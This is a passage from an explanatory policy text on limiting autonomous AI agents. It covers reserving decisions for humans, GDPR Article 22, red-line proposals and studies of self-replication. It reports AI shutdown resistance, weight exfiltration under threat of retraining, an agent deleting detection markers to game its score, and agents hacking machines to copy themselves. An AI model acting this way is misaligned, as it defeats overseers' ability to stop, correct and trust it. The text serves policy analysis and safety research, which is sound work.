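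A common rule also has to bind every competitor. Regulators can do this for brokers on an exchange. Since 2011, the SEC has required brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders above set limits. Knight's compliance staff had wrongly concluded that the firm met this requirement. Network defenders have a harder problem because attackers will not agree to slow down. Armies facing an enemy's autonomous weapons have the same problem unless a treaty binds both sides. Defenders can still limit fast responses to reversible actions, such as disconnecting an infected computer for an hour.

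### Questions for judging a claim that supervision is impossible

1. Which decision is too fast or too remote? Compare the time before irreversible harm with the time a person needs to notice, decide and act. If the payments agent's invoices are due in 30 days, somebody has time to check a payment of 250,000 euros.
2. Is a person unable to approve each action, or also unable to stop the whole system? Knight's staff could have disconnected the router, so an off-switch and a clear rule for using it would have helped.
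3. What causes the lack of time? If the cause is a rival or a budget, ask whether a common rule could restore the time, and who would lose by it.
4. What have people fixed beforehand, and what enforces it? Disregard any limit that works only if somebody is watching a screen.
5. What will the system do when it meets something nobody foresaw? Test the fallback under the conditions in which the system will work, since stopping may be the most dangerous thing it can do.
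6. How long will it run before people can check it again? Shorten that period if errors build up, as they did in Perseverance's estimate of its position.
7. Who would bear the worst failure? If strangers would, the standard should be much stricter than for a probe that can destroy only itself.

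## Identifying decisions that should stay with people however well machines perform

Most objections to autonomous agents weaken as the agents make fewer mistakes. The objection that some decisions about people should be made by other people does not, because it applies whatever the error rate. Hardly anyone minds if a rover chooses its own way around a rock, but many people would mind if a machine chose how long someone spends in prison, even if it chose better than a judge.

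### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning its user's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might one day treat patients.

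Weizenbaum distinguished calculation, which follows rules to a result, from judgement, which draws on what people learn by having a body, growing up and living among others. He accepted that a computer might sometimes reach the right decision in a court case or a psychiatric assessment, but he thought people ought not to give it such work because it would decide on a basis that nobody should accept.

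Weizenbaum's claim is about what people ought to do, so no test score can refute it. But his critics can ask why the basis for a decision should matter to a defendant who would get the same sentence from a judge or a machine. Writers on autonomous weapons have tried to answer that question.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations. In a 2013 report on weapons that choose their own targets, he asks whether it would be wrong to let them decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. If it would, he argues, no level of technical performance could justify using them.

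This view rests on the belief that a person has to make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each death. Heyns writes that machines "lack morality and mortality". A soldier can also show mercy that the rules don't require. An army of machines built to meet the legal minimum couldn't do that, although it would also be free of human cruelty.

The philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of law. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) describes his main example, the rule that soldiers may target a civilian only if the civilian's actions do enough military harm, cause it directly and are meant to help one side. Applying these tests takes interpretation, and Asaro argues that the law assumes a human will do it. He thinks justice in general also requires a human to weigh the evidence, consider other interpretations and reach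 an informed opinion.

One argument for keeping some decisions with people is that nobody may take a life without considered human judgement. Another is that the person affected should be able to appeal to the humanity of whoever decides. The second argument is stronger in civilian life than in war, because an asylum seeker can speak to an official face to face, while a soldier under fire rarely gets to plead with the enemy.

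### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser add two arguments, which Danaher discusses in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015). The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, and robots can only follow rules. Danaher objected that a machine might learn from examples instead. Language models now learn that way, which weakens the argument, though people still dispute whether what they learn amounts to moral judgement.

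The second argument, which has lasted better, is that even a machine that always did what morality requires would not do it for moral reasons. Many people would object to sending a soldier who enlisted out of hatred for the enemy's ethnic group, even if he never broke a rule of war. A machine has no such hatred, but on this view it has no good motives either, and an army should want good motives behind its decisions to kill.

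Real armies cannot guarantee good motives. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) argues that a machine incapable of acting for a wrong reason is preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. In Danaher's example, a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Choosing the soldier for the sake of better reasons would mean 150 more wrong targets over 1,000 attacks.

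Purves and his colleagues concede some of this. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) cites them as critics who do not demand a total ban. It is therefore better to treat motives as one consideration that a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh.

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest that when combatants give up their right not to be targeted, they give it up only to other humans. This would explain why a machine's accuracy doesn't settle whether it should be allowed to target them, but it assumes an agreement that few soldiers have ever made explicit.

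### Vague dignity and fewer errors

In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, Birnbacher (2016) calls dignity an "essentially open concept". This openness helps hostile governments agree on treaty wording, but it also makes dignity a poor basis for a prohibition. According to Zając, Birnbacher objects to three loose uses of the word: applying it to humanity as a whole, calling every immoral act a violation of dignity, and using it to express disgust or end a discussion. Critics of a machine should be able to say whom it wrongs and how.

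Sharkey supports a ban on autonomous weapons but advises against resting the case for one on dignity alone. People on both sides of the abortion debate appeal to dignity, and its meaning varies between cultures. A remotely controlled missile can also terrorise civilians, so weapons that don't choose their own targets can harm dignity too.

A narrower claim avoids most of these problems. Before a grave decision goes against someone, they should be able to put their case to a person who understands what the loss would mean and has the power to prevent it. This is an individual right, and an inspector can check whether an institution respects it. Zając would reply that a process that reliably gives the right result cannot be arbitrary. That is a good answer to a worry about results, but an employee dismissed without a hearing still has a complaint, even if the dismissal was deserved.

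A harder objection is that the people affected may prefer fewer errors. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill instantly could spare people slow and degrading deaths. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues that, in civilian life, unbiased robots could administer and enforce the law better than people, who have prejudices.

Suppose 3,000 asylum applicants are entitled to asylum, and that officials would wrongly refuse 10 per cent of them (300 people), while a machine would wrongly refuse 4 per cent (120 people). Insisting on human decisions would send 180 more people back into danger, and protecting their dignity would be a strange reason to do that.

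A third option is for the machine to grant claims by itself and pass every proposed refusal to an official, who would hear the applicant and could overturn the refusal. If officials overturned half of the 120 wrongful refusals, 60 people would still be wrongly refused, but everyone refused would have had a hearing. The state would have to pay for about 7,000 hearings and accept that officials would sometimes grant claims from people who did not qualify. The arrangement also fails if officials copy the machine, as some of the radiologists described earlier did.

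Officials may copy a machine's recommendation because they have no time to reach their own. Someone with 20 hearings in a seven-hour day has 21 minutes for each, including reading the file. Under those conditions, an applicant can get no more consideration from a person than from a machine. An institution that reserves a decision for people must therefore give them enough time and whatever else they need to oversee it effectively. If it will not, the dignity argument gives applicants little reason to prefer an official, and the institution should use the more accurate process.

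### How far the argument reaches into civilian life

In his 2013 report, Heyns extends the principle beyond killing to decisions that subject people to "other grave consequences", and contrasts a machine that judges whether a tennis ball is out with one that decides a court case. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) notes that he also applied the dignity argument to the use of force by police.

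Heyns later went much further, arguing that replacing human decisions undermines what makes life valuable and proposing human control as a guiding principle for AI in general (*Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, 2017, quoted by Sharkey). This is too broad, since software that matches invoices to orders doesn't make anyone's life less valuable. The argument is convincing only when one party has great power over another and uses it against them.

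| Decision | What a machine could do alone | What should stay with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentence | Find comparable cases and the range the law allows | Choosing the sentence after hearing the defendant |
| Removing a child | Alert a social worker at any hour | Separating the child from its parents |
| Asylum | Grant claims that clearly qualify | Refusing a claim |
| Ending treatment | Monitor the patient and estimate the chance of recovery | Withdrawing life support from a patient who cannot decide |
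| Dismissal | Record hours and completed work | Dismissing someone for conduct or performance |

Sentencing is the clearest case, because a judge condemns the defendant on behalf of a community as well as imposing a penalty. A fixed fine for speeding carries much less condemnation, and few drivers would ask for a hearing if the camera was accurate. Patients who are able to decide about their own treatment should do so. The decision is harder when the patient is unconscious and somebody has to work out what they would have wanted, often with relatives who disagree.

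Dismissing an employee is a borderline case. Most people find other work, and many human managers dismiss staff abruptly. But a dismissal for poor performance is a judgement on a person, and the employee may know something the records leave out, such as an illness or a broken machine. A firm that closes a whole site has less need to hear each worker, since no individual's circumstances would change the decision.

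### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law contains a limited version of this principle. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

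There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive information, such as health data. A separate directive covers police work and criminal justice.

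Article 22 therefore reserves no decision for people absolutely. Under the exceptions, a machine can decide first and the person affected has to object afterwards, which is weak protection for someone who has already lost their income. The word "solely" also makes it possible to evade the rule in the way Green described, by adding an official who approves everything.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, by leaving the final step to someone else. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have avoided Article 22 because it granted no loans, and the lender could not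 have explained a score it had not calculated. By the same reasoning, an agent that only recommends dismissals could fall under Article 22 if managers nearly always follow its recommendations. The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a result, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough.

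Legislators have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an organisation could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain, which kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, passed a law in 2025 that confines the strict limits mainly to decisions using sensitive data. For other significant decisions, the law relies on safeguards such as the right to human intervention.

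### Amodei's statement on self-determination

The heads of AI companies argued publicly about the same principle in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic staff expect people to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases people should. Supporters of this view cite driverless cars, arguing that once machines demonstrably prevent more deaths than people do, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

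Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, which is the central claim of the dignity argument. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

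Amodei replied on 25 November, the day the report appeared. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

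The stated positions are close, since Sam Altman of OpenAI had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro. The distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for cars and drugs, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. Deciding an asylum claim is a task with a beginning and an end, but it is also an act of government. A series of tasks can also add up to governing. If agents write a minister's briefings, rank the options and draft the law, the minister who signs it may have done little of the governing.

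Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that the appeal to democracy comes too late, because no public has voted on whether companies should build AI meant to replace human labour. In this sense, self-determination means deciding whether to develop the technology at all. Reserving certain decisions for people cannot resolve that objection, because it assumes that capable machines will exist.

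### Criteria for reserving a decision

The dignity argument supports a list of decisions reserved for people, but not a ban on autonomous agents in general. An agent could run for months and write its own code without making any of those decisions. SCHUFA's credit score was not an agent, yet it helped decide whether people got loans. The argument applies to particular decisions, so a legislature or a firm can consider each one separately.

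1. Does the decision go against a particular person? Choosing a route or a drug molecule does not, and nor does granting what someone asked for.
2. Could the person lose something they cannot get back or replace, such as life, liberty, a child or a place of safety?
3. Does it call for a judgement about what the person deserves or needs? A rule that leaves nothing to interpret gives a human decision-maker little to add.
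4. Could the person say something that would change the result? If so, somebody has to hear it before the decision takes effect.
5. Has the person freely chosen the machine? The choice counts only if a human decision is available on similar terms, which is rarely true for a prisoner or a job applicant.
6. Is there time for a person to decide? If not, limit the machine to a temporary step that protects someone, and have a person decide what happens next.
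7. How many more errors would people make? Publish the estimate. If the difference is large, let the machine make the favourable decisions and have people hear the rest.

A decision should stay with people if the first four answers are yes and the fifth is no. The last two answers affect how to arrange this, though a very large difference in errors would be a reason to reconsider it.

Paying an invoice fails the first test, so the payments agent can keep working alone within the bank's limits. Suppose the firm also wants an agent to decide whether to dismiss the clerk who used to check the payments. That decision passes the first, third and fourth tests, and also the second if the clerk is unlikely to find other work. The firm should then give the agent no means of ending anyone's employment. A manager who is free to disagree with the agent's assessment should hear from the clerk before making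 the decision.

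## Choosing where to stop: replication, self-modification, self-funding and other proposed limits

If people reserve only a few decisions for themselves, agents can still do nearly everything else, including things that could make them hard to stop. Scientists and campaigners have therefore proposed limits on capability, autonomy or use beyond which nobody should build or deploy an agent. Some of these limits would forbid a single behaviour, such as an agent copying itself to other computers, while others would ban many of the agents now on sale.

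### Limits on what an agent may do

In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists, published a list of "red lines" after a meeting in Beijing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers making exact copies and building new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four lines rule out gaining undue power, helping people design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks, and misleading designers or regulators about any of these.

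The scientists feared that misuse or loss of control could be catastrophic. They would require developers to show, through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that a system will not cross a line.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025 with the support of more than 300 prominent people, asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers endorse no particular line but give examples. One would ban systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Another, the termination principle, would ban systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost". The organisers suggest an international body could check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

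Small differences in wording change what these limits prohibit. Many cloud services start extra copies of a program when demand rises. The Global Call's example would allow this because the operator has authorised it. The Beijing wording also requires human assistance, and a strict regulator could decide that a copy started automatically had none. The Global Call's example exempts minor improvements by adding "significantly", but someone then has to decide which improvements are significant.

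A year later, two of the groups behind the Global Call joined another to press for a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit the practice "until it can be done safely". The signatories argue that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and that self-improvement would widen the gap. They object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want a common threshold that outsiders verify, though they do not propose a figure.

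Two colleagues at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, have proposed different limits on recursive self-improvement. On 24 September, Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called for a halt to its development. Four days later, Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, wanted countries to press companies to limit its use until research has made it safe. A limit would let some of the work continue, but it would be harder to check than a halt.

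### Limits on a kind of agent

A ban on a behaviour is hard to apply if nobody can safely test for it. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, Science, 2024) argues that this is the case for capable long-term planning agents, which choose between plans according to how well they expect each to serve a goal over a long period. An agent that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to do harm is dangerous to run. The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind, and that governments should control the resources needed to build them.

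Agents in the July tests at both OpenAI and AISI acted against real organisations, which illustrates the danger. But the tests also count against the argument, because the agents misbehaved while they were still being tested.

The wider research is inconclusive. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) judged the quality of 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. None gave strong evidence that its results would hold in real use. They suspect that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous abilities, a view that supports Cohen and colleagues. However, they found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell a test from real use, though this was the only verdict that changed direction when they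 scored the studies more generously.

The planning proposal would rule out a lot of useful work, since running a supply chain or a research programme means planning for months or years. Its boundary is also unclear, because a developer could train an agent only on day-long tasks and then have it work through a hundred of them in sequence.

Anthony Aguirre proposes to stop at systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but narrow, and a chatbot is general but does little by itself. Aguirre is most worried about systems that are strong in all three, because he expects them to take power from people rather than give it to them. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) wants definitions of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible, but none of the three properties has an agreed unit. He therefore relies heavily on hardware controls. Inspectors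 can count and audit computing power, and manufacturers could build chips that reveal their location, connect only to approved chips and stop working unless a regulator renews their licence.

The most immediate demand came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on 10 October 2026, after news of further incidents at Anthropic. *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026) calls on companies to withdraw these agents until they can fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". In August, according to *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham, 2026), he had called only for compulsory best practices, such as monitoring agents and checking that sandboxes work, with criminal liability for firms that neglect them and cause harm.

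In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) focuses on internet access because he considers "powerful" too vague. He thinks it matters more whether people can control a model and whether it has free access to the internet. An inspector can check a product's internet access in an afternoon. But a recall based on internet access would remove browser agents and many coding agents, including ones that have harmed nobody, and it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

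Some proposals go further. More than 60 organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). A bill in the US Congress would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI (Euronews, *A gamble with our lives*, 2026).

### Whether agents can already copy themselves

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the software that runs them. Replication worries people because shutting down one computer does not stop a copy on another.

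In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing statement, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They reported that agents built on two downloadable models made working copies of themselves, one in five of ten trials and the other in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, a smaller model succeeded 70 per cent of the time. The follow-up did not test the hardest part, gaining access to another machine, because the agents already had access to the one they copied themselves to.

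RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025, covers more of the process but tests the steps separately. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts works, so a model can reach 50 per cent if each attempt has a chance of about 7 per cent. Even a model with a 50 per cent chance of success on a single attempt in each area would have only a 6 per cent chance of getting through all four in a row (0.5⁴), if the results were independent.

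AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that several of these skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for replication as "speculative" because the Fudan study and RepliBench supported opposite conclusions.

A later experiment combined these steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put an agent on one computer and told it to break into another and install a working copy of a model there. The Qwen models in the table, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models cannot reach their own weights, so they copied one of the Qwen models instead.

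| Model | Released | Working copy, leaving out runs where the model refused | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | 33% | 27% |

The published success rates leave out refusals, which is right for measuring ability but overstates how often a model would comply when asked. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs. In a separate trial on four computers across three continents, Qwen3.6-27B received one instruction and then spread from its first computer through the other three in two hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

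The researchers built the target machines with an easily exploited weakness and none of the usual defences, and told the agent where to find them. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find a poorly protected machine with a suitable graphics chip, which Air and colleagues consider the main obstacle. Claude and GPT would also have to get hold of their own weights. The experiment therefore shows that current models can do the whole job in an easy setting, but not that one could survive on the internet.

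A limit worded as a ban on systems that are *able* to copy themselves has already been passed, since people can download a model that does so under easy conditions. Legislators could still ban the act of unauthorised copying, or require developers to prevent it. Some companies, meanwhile, have relaxed their own policies on replication. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not hold up a release.

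Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. Making more copies is an obvious way to keep a service running, so the attempts need not reflect any wish to survive. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations.

The danger of replication depends on whether copies multiply faster than people remove them. If a copy tries *a* targets before somebody shuts it down and each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, it leaves *a* × *s* new copies on average. With three attempts per copy and a success rate of 19 per cent, each copy leaves 0.57 new ones and the population dies out. At 33 per cent, the population roughly replaces itself. At 81 per cent, each copy leaves 2.4 new ones, and the fifth generation has about 85 members. The figure of three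 attempts is invented, but the example shows why a moderate rise in ability could turn a population that would die out into one that grows rapidly.

Replication leaves traces, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics chips and network scans, but AI companies produce similar traffic every day. Each copy in the experiment took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. Detection would be easier if each authorised copy carried a registration that a cloud provider could check. Requiring registration would forbid little useful work, because a firm that needs more copies can authorise them.

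### Three kinds of self-modification

A self-modifying agent may edit its scaffold, its model or the controls that let people stop it, and each kind of change needs a different limit.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold while the underlying model stays the same. The agent proposes a change to its own program, and the system scores the new version on coding tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 per cent on one standard test and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on another.

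The researchers ran the system in a sandbox, but one experiment showed why people worry about it. They asked the agent to stop inventing the results of tools it had not run. One version scored highly by removing the markers the researchers used to detect invented results, although they had told it to leave the markers alone. The scaffold often also contains the permission settings, so an agent free to edit all of it could delete its own approval step.

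A ban on all such editing would forbid ordinary work, since developers use coding agents to improve those agents' own software. People can at least read changes to a scaffold. A developer can let the agent propose changes, keep the permission settings and tests in files the agent cannot alter, and have a person approve each new version.

Retraining changes the model's weights, and nobody can read billions of altered numbers to see what a change will do. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training examples and then learn from them. People designed the procedure and chose the tasks, so this was far from an AI system running its own development. But in larger versions, the model's output would shape its successor, and mistakes or unwanted goals could pass from one to the next. Retraining a frontier model takes a lot of computing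 power, so an auditor with access to the developer's records could see that it had happened, but would find it harder to tell how much of the work people had directed.

A limit on retraining would sacrifice more benefits than a limit on scaffolds, because AI-assisted training is one way to get better models, including safer ones. A developer could still accept a rule requiring a named person to approve each training run and test the resulting model before using it to train another model.

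Almost no useful work requires an agent to change its own shutdown controls. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025) reports that in 79 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with a script that was about to shut it down. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in seven.

Other studies found similar conduct under rather artificial conditions. Uuk and colleagues describe a test of 16 models in which a model could preserve its goal only through a harmful act. The models may have been acting out a role or solving a puzzle. In another study, Claude 3 Opus read that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests, and it then tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in a control condition. Uuk and colleagues consider the evidence for self-preservation weak but positive.

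Developers can guard against this conduct without knowing what causes it. The off-switch should be outside the agent's reach, for instance with the company that supplies its computing power, and someone should test the switch from time to time by turning the agent off without warning.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

An owner can usually stop an agent by no longer paying for the computers it runs on. The owner would lose that check if the agent earned money and paid its own bills. The agent would not need to earn much. Air and colleagues estimate that a single chip able to run Qwen3.6-27B rents for one to two dollars an hour, or 24 to 48 dollars a day.

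The best-known cases include only part of this loop. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost money, partly by selling goods below cost. People stocked the shelves, and Anthropic paid for the computing. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, and its followers later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more. Ayrey kept control of the wallet, so the money did not make the chatbot independent.

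In the experiment by Air and colleagues, agents broke into machines instead of renting them. An agent with money could rent a computer and copy itself onto it. If it earned 60 dollars a day and spent 48 on its own computer, after four days it could pay for a second copy's first day.

The Beijing statement covers self-funding only through a vague line against an AI system acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". A ban on agents holding money would be clearer, but it would also forbid shopping agents and the payments agent. A narrower rule would require every account that pays for an agent's computing to belong to an identified person or company that can close it. Banks and cloud providers could check this when they open an account. Cryptocurrency is harder to supervise because anyone can create a wallet without proving who they are.

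### Where narrow limits fail

Narrow limits are easier to check. An inspector can find out whether a person approved a copy of an agent, whether an off-switch works or who owns an account. It is much harder to establish that an agent is too intelligent or plans too far ahead.

An agent's abilities usually develop gradually. Suppose a law forbids an agent to improve its score on some test by more than 10 per cent without approval. An agent that improves by 5 per cent at a time never breaks this rule, yet after ten changes its score is 63 per cent higher. The law should therefore measure improvement from the last version people approved, though the choice of test would still matter.

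Abilities can also combine. An agent might fail every test of breaking into other machines, but be allowed to spend 100 dollars a day on computing for its work and to edit its own scaffold. Each permission is ordinary, but together they let the agent rent a computer and run a version of itself there without needing approval. Bengio similarly argued at a United Nations meeting that serious risk arises when an unwanted goal, the ability to pursue it and a setting that allows the system to act come together (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026)). Uuk and colleagues assess each dangerous property separately and acknowledge that they do not model how the properties combine.

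This is the best argument for the broader proposals of Cohen and colleagues and of Aguirre, which look at the agent as a whole. But Aguirre relies on hardware controls, which work best against huge systems, and Qwen3.6-27B copied itself on machines with one suitable chip each. The termination principle deals with combinations more directly, because an agent that nobody can stop breaks the rule, whatever mixture of abilities made it unstoppable. Its weakness is that an inspector might discover the breach too late to do anything about it. Testers can reduce that risk by giving an agent all its intended tools, money and permissions at once in a closed environment and then trying to shut it down.

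### Choosing a limit

| Proposed limit | Wording | Main reason | How somebody could detect a breach | Useful work it would forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement (IDAIS) | "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Loss of control could be catastrophic | Developers' tests, records of approved copies | Some automatic scaling, agents that improve their own code |
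| Termination principle (*Global Call for AI Red Lines*) | "cannot be immediately terminated" | People must be able to regain control | Unannounced shutdown tests | Almost none |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI Safety Connect) | "until it can be done safely" | Progress would outrun institutions | Audits inside AI companies, once there is a threshold | Some AI-led research, including on safety |
| Long-term planning (Cohen and colleagues) | "sufficiently capable" agents | Tests are dangerous or uninformative | Reports on the resources used in training | Agents that manage long projects |
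| Autonomy, generality and intelligence together (Aguirre) | Strong in all three at once | Such systems would take power from people | Audits of computing power, controls in chips | General-purpose autonomous workers |
| Recall (Marcus) | "open-ended AI agents with internet access" | Repeated incidents | Checks on products' internet access | Browser agents and many coding agents |

A good stopping point should take effect before the harm becomes irreversible, and outsiders should be able to check compliance without relying on the developer's word. It should apply inside laboratories as well as to products. Its supporters should also find out whether existing systems are already past it. If they are, the proposal would mean withdrawing systems already in use, and its supporters should say what will happen to them.

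The more valuable the work a limit forbids, the more evidence is needed to justify it. Requiring a working off-switch outside the agent's control prevents so little useful work that the weak evidence of shutdown resistance is enough to justify it. Weak evidence is also enough to justify requiring human authorisation for each copy or group of copies, and an identified owner for the account that pays for them. Requiring a person to approve each retraining run hinders more useful work, but the harm it could prevent is also greater, and only a few companies retrain frontier models.

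The evidence about present agents is not yet strong enough to justify banning long-term planning or recalling most of them, because either step would sacrifice so much useful work. A regulator could instead use long-term planning, or Aguirre's combination of properties, to decide which agents need a licence, since a vague boundary does less damage when crossing it leads to an inspection instead of a ban. If agents' abilities grew much faster than the tests for them, stopping at a broad and imprecise line could be safer than waiting for a better one.

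The payments agent does not need to copy itself, edit its scaffold, retrain its model or pay for its own computing. The finance director can ask the supplier to remove these abilities without making the agent worse at paying invoices.

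## Judging frontier developers' plans and pauses

Only a few companies retrain frontier models, so a limit on AI systems that build their successors would mainly affect those companies. Some began voluntarily pausing work in 2026, while still developing systems meant to take over more of their research. A legislator deciding whether voluntary restraint is enough needs to compare what the companies plan with what they have given up.

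### What the companies are trying to build

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher, planned for March 2028. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked.

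The definition of an intern doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. In October agents still failed to finish most multi-hour tasks without help, and their success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports OpenAI's estimates as 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The September report says that over half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The figures are rough, because OpenAI used an AI agent to classify those outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, but they describe a system that does a lot of research work and still depends on people to direct it.

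In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive is more guarded about the same process, which he thinks companies should pursue very carefully, "if at all" (Amodei, 2026). He attributes the faster progress since about the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Koray Kavukcuoglu also attributes part of Google DeepMind's recent gains to AI's help in building models.

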